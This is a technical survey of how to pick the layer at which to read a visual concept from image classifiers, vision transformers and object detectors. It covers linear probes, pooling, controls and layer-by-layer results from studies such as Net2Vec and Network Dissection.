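# Choosing the layer at which to read a visual concept in image classifiers, vision transformers and object detectors

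## What it means to read a visual concept from a layer

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Between the pixels and the scores are dozens of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The pixels and scores have obvious meanings, but the numbers in between come without labels. Much interpretability research tries to connect them to concepts, which are things people have words for, such as "wheel", "stripes" or "distant car". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept only by a set of example images, so it need not be one of the network's own classes. Reading a concept from a layer means predicting, from that layer's numbers alone, whether or where the concept appears in a picture, and how well this works depends heavily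 on the layer.

### One photograph in two networks

A street photograph of 224 by 224 pixels might show a parked car near the camera and another car far down the road. The image starts as a grid with three numbers in each cell, for red, green and blue. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the products. One filter's results over all positions form one channel. A layer's output for one image is therefore an activation map with C channels on a grid of H by W cells, where each cell holds a vector of C numbers.

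The grid shrinks and the vectors get longer deeper in the network. The four stages of ResNet-50 produce maps of 56 × 56 cells with 256 channels, 28 × 28 with 512, 14 × 14 with 1,024 and 7 × 7 with 2,048. The stride, which is the number of input pixels between neighbouring cells, grows from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. If the parked car is 120 pixels wide, it spans about thirty cells after the first stage and about four after the last. A distant car 12 pixels wide spans three cells after the first stage and less than half a cell after the last. A later section covers this problem.

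Stride gives the spacing of the cells, but the receptive field, the region of the input that can influence one cell, is usually much wider than that spacing. For a network with a single path, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width as 1 plus a sum over layers, where each layer contributes its filter width minus one, times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. ResNet-50 opens with a filter 7 pixels wide and then a pooling window of width 3, both with stride 2. Each cell after the pooling therefore depends on a patch 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels wide, although neighbouring cells are only 4 pixels apart. By the last stage, the formula gives a region wider than the whole photograph. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence follows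 a Gaussian distribution and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

A vision transformer handles the same photograph quite differently. In the design of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the network first cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide there are 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 of them, a 14 × 14 grid, and a learned linear map turns each into a vector (768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model). The network adds a code for each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Then come the blocks, twelve of them in ViT-Base. Each block does two things to the sequence z:

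z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z_new = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Attention mixes information between positions. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector at each position, and this running sum is the residual stream. A final linear layer computes the class scores from the class token.

The grid of a plain vision transformer never shrinks, so its stride stays at 16 pixels in every block. Its receptive field covers the whole image from the first block on, because attention connects every position with every other. A vector at the position of the parked car can therefore hold information from the far end of the street. Because networks differ in their number of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the whole. Block 6 of 12 and block 12 of 24 both have a relative depth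 of 0.5.

A classifier gives the whole photograph one score per class. An object detector returns a list of predictions, and *FQDet* (2022) defines each prediction as a box, a class label and a confidence score. Engineers divide a detector into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone turns the image into activation maps; *MMDetection* (2019) gives the example of a ResNet-50 without its last layer. The neck combines maps from several stages of the backbone across resolutions, and the head computes the boxes and classes from the result. A detector thus has several maps of different strides side by side, so anyone reading "car" from it has to choose a resolution as well as a depth.

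### Whether a concept is present, and where

Suppose the concept is "wheel". The simplest way to test for it at layer l is

p(x) = σ(w · pool(fₗ(x)) + b)

Here fₗ(x) is the activation map for image x, and pool averages each channel over the grid to give C numbers. The vector w holds one weight per channel, b is an offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. An analyst fits w and b on images with and without wheels while keeping the network frozen. This is a linear probe, and its performance on held-out images measures how linearly readable "wheel" is at that layer. A layer sweep repeats the same fit and test at many layers.

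Leaving out the pooling gives a prediction for every cell (i, j):

p(x)ᵢⱼ = σ(w · fₗ(x)ᵢⱼ + b)

The usual score for this task, concept segmentation, is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted and true regions for a wheel each cover 30 pixels and share 20, they cover 40 pixels in total, so the IoU is 20/40, or 0.5.

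Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used both kinds of probe in *Net2Vec*. Their segmentation probe has no offset, and its inputs are activations set to 1 above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each channel exceeds its threshold only 0.5% of the time.

The two formulas test different things. With the same w and b, the image-level sum (before σ) is exactly the average of the cell-level sums, so a wheel that fills one cell of a 7 × 7 map gets 1/49 of the weight. An image-level probe can also succeed without detecting wheels, because photographs with wheels tend to contain asphalt, and weights that respond to asphalt will predict "wheel" fairly well. A cell-level probe has to separate the wheel from the road beside it in the same picture, which is harder, and it needs training images with the wheels outlined. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole map into one long vector. This keeps the positions, but at the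 last stage of ResNet-50 it requires 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 weights for a single concept.

Kim and colleagues call the weight vector that separates examples of a concept from other examples a concept activation vector (CAV). A CAV represents a concept with a weighted combination of many channels, whereas earlier work looked for a single filter per concept. In AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, Fong and Vedaldi found that weighted combinations beat the best single filter on average, by up to a factor of four even for something as simple as a colour. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) instead fits a separate segmentation vector to each image, called a local concept embedding (LoCE). A collection of LoCEs can show whether "car" forms one group in a layer or several. A common check on such groups is cluster purity, the share of items in a cluster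 that belong to its most common concept, averaged over clusters and weighted by cluster size.

### Why a linear model, and why depth can help

A linear probe is useful for two reasons, although a nonlinear one would often score higher. Alain and Bengio (2016), who brought the method to image networks, point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that a classifier's last layer is itself linear. A linear probe therefore measures how far an earlier layer already has the form that the last layer needs. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so local minima can't distort a comparison between layers.

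The stronger reason is that a probe with hidden layers can do part of the computation itself. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method in language processing, Belinkov describes a test by Hewitt and Liang, who also trained probes on randomised labels that a probe can only memorise. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones. For nonlinear probes the gap tended to be small, so a high score was weak evidence about the network. Belinkov also reports the contrary advice of Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. That advice is sound for testing whether the information is there at all, but someone choosing a layer usually wants to know how accessible it is.

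Information about a concept can become more accessible with depth, even though the amount of information cannot increase. A layer computes its output only from its input, so it cannot add anything about the photograph that was not in the pixels. Alain and Bengio cite the formal version, the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. They illustrate the difference between information and accessibility with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would not quickly recognize the lion in it.

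Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a quantity. They fix a family V of permitted models and define

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V is the lowest expected log loss that any model in V can reach when it predicts Y, without X in the first term and with X in the second. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is linear readability measured in bits, and computation can increase it, much as decrypting a message makes its content easier to predict.

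The smallest example is XOR, "one or the other but not both". Let a and b be two activations, each 0 or 1, that mark whether a car's left and right headlamps are lit. The concept is "exactly one headlamp lit". A linear probe needs a score w₁a + w₂b + c that is positive for that concept and negative otherwise. The two positive cases require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The two negative cases require c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No weights satisfy both. Now insert one layer with two units, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1):

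| a | b | Exactly one lit? | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | −½ |

The last column is a linear function of h₁ and h₂, and its sign classifies every row correctly. If the four cases are equally common, the linear version of Xu and colleagues' measure is 0 bits before the layer and approaches 1 bit after it as the probe's weights grow large, while the mutual information with the concept is 1 bit both before and after. However, the second and third rows now have identical activations, so "left headlamp lit", which any probe could read directly from a, is no longer fully recoverable. The best layer for one concept may therefore not be the best for another.

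### The first layer-by-layer measurements

Alain and Bengio fitted probes after each of the sixteen residual blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a photograph belonged to. The probes' error on validation images was 99% on the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step between. They found the same pattern in Inception v3, another convolutional classifier.

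Part of the ResNet-50 result may come from the growing number of channels. Alain and Bengio pooled each map down to one number per channel, so a probe gets 256 numbers in the first stage and 2,048 in the last, and more numbers make the task easier. But the number of channels cannot explain the whole result, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks of the third stage, where every map has 1,024 channels.

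The curve is a limited guide to a concept like "wheel" for two other reasons. First, training pushes the last layer to make exactly these 1,000 classes linearly separable, but it doesn't do the same for wheels. Similarly, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alain and Bengio worked with convolutional networks trained for a single task, and that the final layer need not be the best one in a model meant for many tasks. Second, a concept can become easier to read in deeper layers even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits with random, untrained weights, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers, mostly at the first operation that sets negative values to zero, the same operation the XOR layer above uses. A rise in readability with depth is therefore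 weak evidence of learning until someone compares it with a control, which the next section covers.

### Present, readable, used

A good probe score shows that the layer contains the information and that a linear model can read it, provided the test images are new and the probe has not relied on a stand-in for the concept, such as asphalt. It does not establish the stronger claim that the network uses the information to produce its output. A bad score shows less than people tend to assume. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak, as in the XOR example.

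The third claim needs a different kind of experiment. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) ran both kinds on one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, and fitted linear probes for the count at each layer. They also used activation patching, in which they took a vector from the run on one image, put it in the same layer of the run on another image, and checked whether the predicted count changed accordingly.

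In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the vectors at object positions with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same positions, yet moving a single square's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image shifted the prediction from 1 to 2, even though that position held one square in both images. Probes could read the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the prediction only near the end. The experiment covered one network and 1,000 synthetic images, and patching replaces everything in a vector, so it does not prove that the count itself changed the prediction. It does show that a count can be easy to read from vectors whose replacement leaves the prediction unchanged, and hard to read from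 vectors whose replacement changes it. The results also bear on the "where" question, since late vectors at the position of one square held the total for the whole image.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in a vision transformer classifier, activations in deeper layers represent the class better, but the components that drive the classification overlap less with the most active ones.

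Whether it is enough that a concept can be read from a layer, or the network must also use it, depends on the task. Linear readability is enough for searching an archive for street scenes with distant cars, even if the network never used the information. Explaining why a detector missed a car requires knowing what information the detector used, which a probe cannot establish. Attribution methods, which score how much each input region or activation contributed to an output, try to measure use directly. Kim and colleagues address readability and use in separate steps of one method. They first fit the concept vector, then compute whether a small step along it would raise the class score.

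## How to measure readability layer by layer

Fitting the probes for a layer sweep takes little compute. Most of the work is keeping everything except the layer the same across the curve. The analyst also has to settle the choices below before looking at any test score, because choices made afterwards can make one layer look best when all are equally good.

### The concept, the labels and the list of layers

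A sweep for "wheel" needs photographs with and without wheels. If all the negatives are forests and kitchens, the probe can detect asphalt instead of wheels, and asphalt may be readable at a much shallower layer. Street scenes with no visible wheel make better negatives. Every layer has to get the same images in the same training, validation and test split. Near-duplicates, such as frames of one video, have to stay in the same set.

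The next choice is between image-level and cell-level labels. Fong and Vedaldi fitted both kinds of probe to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and compared the weight vectors of different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cell-level vector for "wheel" was most similar to those for "bicycle" (0.86) and "motorbike" (0.66). The image-level vector was most similar to "headlight" (0.66), with "road" fourth at 0.51. An image-level sweep for "wheel" therefore partly measures how readable street scenes are at each layer. Cell-level labels reduce that problem but are scarcer. Only 682 of the 1,189 concepts they studied in the BRODEN dataset have the outlines needed for cell-level labels.

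The next step is to list the candidate layers in order of relative depth. In ResNet-50, the natural places to read are the outputs of the sixteen residual blocks, after the addition that ends each block. Inside a block, some information bypasses the filters through the shortcut, so a concept can be unreadable from the filters' output and still reach the next block. For a detector, the list should include the branch points, where maps leave the backbone for the neck. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, read Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, at the output of each group of residual blocks and at its neck. A transformer block has several places to read, and a later section covers how to choose the block and the place together. It also matters whether the activations are taken before or after the step that sets negative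 values to zero, because that step can delete information.

### Scale, regularisation and number of channels

Most analysts fit a probe by minimising its prediction loss plus a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². The same λ can constrain the probes at two layers by very different amounts. If one layer's activations are ten times larger, weights a tenth of the size give the same predictions, and the penalty shrinks by a factor of 100. Analysts usually correct for this by standardising each channel, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training images. They then use the validation images to pick λ for each layer from the same list of values. They keep the number of training images, the maximum number of passes over them and the stopping rule the same for every layer.

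Standardising leaves the correlations between channels in place. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out what this does to concept vectors. If the activations form a long, thin cloud, vectors from the origin to two unrelated groups of images can be nearly parallel, and the two concepts then look similar. This is less of a concern for a sweep that compares only accuracies, but it can mislead anyone who compares the vectors themselves. Whitening removes the correlations with

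z ↦ W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here μ is the mean activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. For 2,048 channels, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred concept images. Chen and colleagues build whitening into the network and train it further, so they examine a modified network.

The number of channels is harder to equalise. A linear probe with C weights and an offset can fit any yes/no labelling of up to C + 1 images, barring coincidences in the data. With 1,000 training images, a probe on the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last stage can therefore fit random labels perfectly, while a probe on the 256 channels of the first stage generally cannot. This makes training accuracy useless for comparing the two layers, and even test accuracy depends on the probe's size as well as the layer's content.

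One way to compare layers of different widths is to give every layer's probe the same number of inputs, for example 256 random combinations of the layer's channels. Another, from Fong and Vedaldi, is to fit the full probe, keep the F channels with the largest absolute weights, and refit on those alone. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, cell-level performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, it then dropped with more channels, so a wide layer can also be at a disadvantage. If readability still rises with depth at equal F, the growing number of channels did not cause the rise.

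### Pooling can change the ranking of layers

An image-level probe also needs a rule for turning a grid into one number per channel. A small calculation shows how much depends on the rule. Take one channel on a 7 × 7 map, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every cell. A wheel raises a single cell by 4. A night scene raises all 49 cells by 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative images and the best possible threshold, the accuracies are:

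| Concept | Mean over the grid | Maximum over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel (one cell, +4) | 61% | 89% |
| Night (all cells, +0.5) | 96% | 71% |

The mean reduces the wheel's signal to 4/49 of a unit, while the maximum discards 48 of the 49 small pieces of evidence for night. A compromise is to take the maximum within small windows and average the results.

Mean pooling also leaves more noise in the later layers of a convolutional network, because the grid shrinks with depth. A wheel that fills one cell of a 7 × 7 map fills 64 cells of the 56 × 56 map after ResNet-50's first stage. It covers 1/49 of both maps, so it raises the mean by the same amount, but averaging over 3,136 cells leaves one-eighth as much noise as averaging over 49. With the same +4 in each wheel cell, mean pooling would give 99% accuracy at the first stage and 61% at the last. These figures assume independent noise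 in each cell, but noise in neighbouring cells is correlated in real networks, so the true advantage is smaller. Still, mean pooling can make the curve for a small object fall with depth even though the signal in each cell is as clear as before. The simplest safeguard is to run the sweep with both pooling rules and see whether the peak moves.

### Net2Vec's cell-level probe

Cell-level probes avoid pooling, but their predictions lie on a coarse grid and the outlines are in pixels. Net2Vec connects the two in four steps:

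1. In each cell, add up the weights w_k of all channels whose activation exceeds that channel's threshold.
2. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the outline by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly.
3. Apply σ to get a probability M_p for each pixel p.
4. Mark every pixel with a probability above ½ and compute the IoU.

The weighted sum and the interpolation are both linear, so their order doesn't affect the result. Doing the sum first takes less computation because only one map has to be enlarged instead of hundreds. The fit produces one vector for the whole dataset. The section on small objects covers how often single-image fits such as LoCEs fail.

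The loss has to deal with the rarity of concept pixels. With y_p = 1 for pixels inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, and N training images that contain the concept, the weighted cross-entropy is

L(w) = −(1/N) Σₓ Σ_p [ α · y_p · log M_p + (1 − α)(1 − y_p) · log(1 − M_p) ]

where α is 1 minus the concept's average share of the image. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the leading minus sign makes the loss positive, and minimising it pushes M_p towards 1 inside the outline and towards 0 outside. The formula that Fong and Vedaldi print contains no logarithms, although their text calls it a binary cross-entropy. Schwalbe describes it as a cross-entropy too, in which each class gets the other class's share of pixels as its weight. The large weight α therefore belongs to the concept pixels. Swapping α and 1 − α would teach the probe to predict empty masks.

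If wheels fill 2% of the pixels, a wheel pixel gets weight α = 0.98 and any other pixel gets 1 − α = 0.02. The two classes then count equally, since 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98 × 0.02. But if q is the true chance that a pixel shows a wheel, given its activations, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is above ½ whenever αq > (1 − α)(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1 − α. The mask therefore covers every pixel with more than a 2% chance of showing a wheel. This tends to make it far too large, which gives it a low IoU.

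That may partly explain a weakness Schwalbe found. For object parts, the original method gave an average IoU below 0.05, which marking every pixel of every image can match. The IoU of that all-positive mask equals the concept's share of the pixels, so it is a natural baseline to draw under the curve. Schwalbe got clearly better results by switching to the Adam optimiser, cutting the batch size from 64 images to 8, raising the learning rate tenfold, and using the Dice loss, 1 − 2ΣM_p y_p / (ΣM_p + Σy_p), which rewards overlap directly. Leaving out the channel thresholds made no noticeable difference. A poor score at some layer can therefore result from a poor fit rather than a problem in the activations.

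Comparing the full probe with the best single channel helps detect such failures. The full probe can always copy one channel by setting the other weights to zero, so if it scores lower than that channel, it has overfitted or failed to converge. In Fong and Vedaldi's sweep over AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the full segmentation probe at least matched the best channel for 91.6% of concepts at the first layer, but for only 75.7% at the fifth. The failures involved concepts with few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, or objects covering less than 1% of the picture, for which training was unstable, particularly on coarse maps. Fitting problems therefore grew with depth and could make deep layers look less readable than they are.

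The score also needs a definition. Fong and Vedaldi mainly report the set IoU, which is the total overlap across all images divided by the total union. Suppose the probe finds a large nearby car with an overlap of 800 pixels and a union of 1,000, and completely misses a distant one with a union of 40. The set IoU is 800/1,040, or 0.77, while the average of the two IoUs is 0.40. Someone interested in distant cars needs the second number, or separate curves by object size. Coarse grids also limit the IoU that any probe can reach, as a later section explains. Net2Vec trains and scores its segmentation probes only on images that contain the concept, so its scores leave out false alarms in other images, which should count when evaluating a search tool.

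A cell-level probe may also have too little context at a shallow layer, where one cell covers a small patch. Schwalbe tested this by letting the probe read a block of neighbouring cells about as large as the target body part. This improved some scores somewhat but rarely changed which layer was best.

### Controls and what they rule out

An untrained network with the same architecture serves as a baseline. It goes through the same sweep, preferably with several random draws of its weights. Anything a probe reads from it comes from the pixels, the architecture and, in a transformer, the position encodings. The gap between the trained and untrained networks' curves estimates what training contributed.

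To check for leaks, the analyst shuffles the labels across images and repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. For a concept present in half the images, the reported accuracy should average 50%. A higher average suggests a leak, such as using the test set to choose the layer.

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which tests for memorisation, can be adapted to images. Each object class gets a random yes/no label, which all its images share in both the training and test sets. If a probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts "has wheels", it may have memorised a list of classes, such as cars, buses and bicycles. The control also accounts for the number of channels in a layer, because more channels make both the real and the random labels easier to memorise.

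If a small nonlinear probe finds the concept where a linear one fails, the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, use a larger nonlinear probe. They copy the part of the network after the chosen layer and retrain the copy to detect the concept, starting from the original weights. They argue that concepts can be hard to separate linearly in early layers, where features are not abstract enough, and in late layers, where the network has mixed the concepts into higher-level ones. They conclude that if even the retrained copy can't detect a concept, the rest of the network could not have used it.

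That conclusion assumes that the retraining worked and had enough examples. The method also gives early layers a much more powerful probe than late ones. The copy that starts at layer 3 has every layer of the copy that starts at layer 4, plus one more, so with perfect training and unlimited data, accuracy could never rise with depth. The curve shows where the concept gets lost, but it doesn't replace the linear curve.

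A linear probe trained to convergence hardly depends on its starting weights. The choice of training images matters more, so repeated runs should change the training subset as well as the seed. Schwalbe found very little variation using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the training data serves once for validation. That dataset had thousands of labelled body parts, and results for a concept with 50 images will vary more. A claim about an architecture also needs several separately trained networks.

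### An example: reading depth from a vision transformer

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, applied two of these controls to a ViT-Base classifier trained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k. Sanghavi read the network after its patch embedding (layer 0) and after each of its twelve blocks, using a linear probe with 769 parameters and an MLP probe with about 197,000. Each probe predicted the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in each 16 × 16 patch. Sanghavi used indoor photographs from the NYU Depth V2 dataset, with 675 for training, 120 for validation and 654 for testing. The errors below are mean absolute errors in units of ten metres, so 0.0875 means 87.5 cm.

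| Layer | Linear, trained network | Linear, random weights | MLP, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 | 0.1110 |
| 4 | 0.0887 | 0.1112 | 0.1007 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 | 0.0934 |
| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 | 0.0920 |
| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 | 0.0947 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 | 0.1261 |

The random network is the most informative comparison. Sanghavi puts its best error at about 0.107, which is better than always guessing the average depth. This is probably because the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces, and the position codes reveal where a patch lies. A probe given only the row and column of each patch would test this directly. Sanghavi reports that training improved the error by 23%, but going from 0.107 to the trained network's 0.0875 is an improvement of 18%. The improvement is 22% when both networks are compared at layer 8, and only 9% at layer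 12.

The control matters even more for a second concept, whether a patch contains an object boundary. Sanghavi scored this by average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks boundary patches above the others. Random guessing would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test set. The linear probe scored 0.833 at layer 5 and 0.617 at layer 12. The layer 12 score is well above chance but only 0.024 above the random network's score of 0.593 at the same layer.

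Sanghavi mainly claims that boundaries are easiest to read at layer 5 and depth two or three layers later, at layer 8. The depth results don't support such an exact location. Layers 5 and 8 tie with an error of 0.0875, and layer 6 is 3 millimetres worse. Each combination of layer, probe and network was run only once, so the variation in error between runs is unknown. It is safer to read the depth results as a plateau from about layer 5 to layer 8, followed by a clear decline by layer 12.

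The MLP had a higher error than the linear probe at every layer in the table except layer 0, and at layer 12 its error of 0.126 exceeded even the random network's. An MLP of this size can match a linear probe almost exactly, so its higher error must come from how it was fitted, and Sanghavi attributes it to overfitting. The linear scores show that depth is linearly readable. The nonlinear control is meant to test whether the last layer holds further information in nonlinear form, which an overfitted MLP can't show but a smaller or more strongly regularised one might.

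Sanghavi also removed the probe's direction from the activations, h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. This raised the probe's error by between 49% and 165%, while removing random directions generally changed it by less than 1%, and Sanghavi concludes that depth is concentrated in one direction. But the removal makes w · h′ zero for every patch, so the unchanged probe returns its offset b everywhere, whatever the layer contains. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test is partly circular but thinks the comparison with random directions makes it meaningful. The comparison doesn't help much, because a random direction in 768 dimensions overlaps little with ŵ, so removing it barely changes the probe's output. An informative test is to fit a new probe after the removal and check whether it can still read depth.

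### Choosing the layer without flattering it

Picking the highest point of a curve favours lucky layers. Suppose a network has 12 equally good layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 200 images. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 points. The largest of 12 independent normal draws lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning layer would look about 4.6 points better than it is. An analyst would report a best layer with 84.6%, and a fresh test set would probably name a different one.

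In practice all layers share the same test images, and a photograph that is hard at one layer tends to be hard at the others. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which brings it to 2.3 points at ρ = 0.75. Choosing the layer on validation images and scoring it on test images removes the bias from the reported accuracy, but the choice among equally good layers still depends on luck. The report should therefore show the whole test curve, with error bars.

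Testing both layers on the same images makes them easier to compare, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose layer 8 gets 166 of 200 images right and layer 6 gets 160. If they disagree on 20 images, layer 8 is right on 13 of those and layer 6 on the other 7. The difference is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, which is weak evidence for preferring layer 8. If several layers are this close, the analyst can choose among them on other grounds, such as a finer grid.

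Error bars for cell-level probes have to come from resampling whole images. Sanghavi's 654 test photographs contain 128,184 patches, but the patches of one room share its lighting, furniture and camera position. Treating them as independent would make the error bars too narrow by a factor of up to 14, the square root of the number of patches per image (196).

### Faults and their signs in the curve

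| Fault | How it shows in the curve | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the background | High scores from shallow layers on; the image-level curve is far above the cell-level one | Use negatives with the same background |
| Deeper layers have more channels | Jumps at the layers where the number of channels grows | Give every layer the same number of inputs |
| Activation scales differ between layers | An isolated dip or peak that moves when λ changes | Standardise; choose λ per layer |
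| Pooling suits some grids better | The peak moves between mean and maximum pooling | Run both |
| The probe overfits | Training scores near 100% while test scores fall; an MLP does worse than a linear probe | Add images or regularisation |
| The fit fails | Scores below the best single channel, or no better than marking every pixel | Change the optimiser or the loss |
| The architecture alone produces the pattern | The untrained network's curve has the same shape | Report the gap between the two curves |
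| The probe memorises classes | The control task's curve rises along with the real one | Test on classes absent from training |
| The analyst picked the layer on test data | One point stands out from a flat curve and moves with new images | Choose on validation images |

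## Which layers to expect in convolutional classifiers

In a convolutional classifier, colours and textures usually show up in early layers, object parts in later ones, and whole objects and scenes near the end. Most of the evidence for this order dates from 2014 to 2020 and comes from AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which newer designs have long surpassed. Much of it also comes from counting the concepts that single channels respond to, and the layer with the highest count for a concept may not be the one where a linear probe detects it best.

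### Why simple concepts come first

One reason is that receptive fields grow with depth. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured them in a network with AlexNet's architecture in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most, covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the network trained on scenes, the region that affected the activation was on average 18 pixels wide after the first pooling layer, 37 after the second and 72 after the last, compared with theoretical widths of 19, 67 and 195. A wheel 30 pixels wide fits into the average region at the second pooling layer. The parked car from the first section, at 120 pixels, is too wide even for the last one, so a channel that responds to such cars is usually responding to only part of them.

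Parts and objects also take more steps to compute. A wheel looks like a circle from the side and a narrow ellipse from the front. The network typically has to detect each shape and combine the results before a single weight vector can work for both views, and each step needs a nonlinearity.

The third reason is that training rewards whatever separates the classes. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and the other on 205 kinds of scene. They ran about 200,000 images through both, half centred on objects and half showing scenes, and picked the 100 images with the highest average activation at each layer. At the second pooling layer, object images made up 55% of the top 100 in the object network and 47% in the scene network. In the last layer before the class scores, the shares were 78% and 24%. The early layers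 of the two networks therefore responded most strongly to similar mixes of images, while the mix at the late layers depended heavily on the classes used in training.

### What single channels respond to

Zhou and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label the channels. Each worker saw the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a channel, named their common theme, marked the regions that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to scenes. The analysis included only channels for which more than 75% of the regions fitted the theme, about 60% of the channels in each layer. Simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the late ones. In the object network, channels for object parts were most frequent around the fourth of the five convolutional layers. The scene network had more object channels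 than the object network, although it was trained without object labels.

*Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the workers' labels with automatic ones. The method marks the cells where a channel is most active, compares them with the outlines of known concepts, and labels the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU. Its journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), describes the same order in AlexNets trained on objects and on scenes, where colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers and parts, objects and scenes are more frequent in the last two.

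However, the automatic labels are less reliable for early layers. Raters checked the labels in the scene-trained AlexNet for channels whose meaning people had agreed on. They accepted 37% of the labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth. *Network Dissection* attributes the low figure to its list of concepts, because the colours and textures in it describe only a minority of first-layer channels well. Automatic counts therefore probably understate how many early channels have a recognisable meaning.

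A later version of the method gives the clearest numbers. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. This network has thirteen convolutional layers in five groups, and conv5_1 and conv5_3 are the first and last layers of the fifth group. The table shows how many different concepts matched at least one channel with an IoU of at least 4%:

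| Layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Both layers have 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, so neither channel count nor stride can explain why the number of object classes nearly doubled. The number of parts peaked at conv5_1, but the drop from 25 to 22 is weak evidence that parts become harder to read, because each channel gets only one label. If a channel matches "wheel" slightly better than "car" in one layer, and its counterpart two layers later matches "car" slightly better, the count loses a part even though the wheel may be just as readable.

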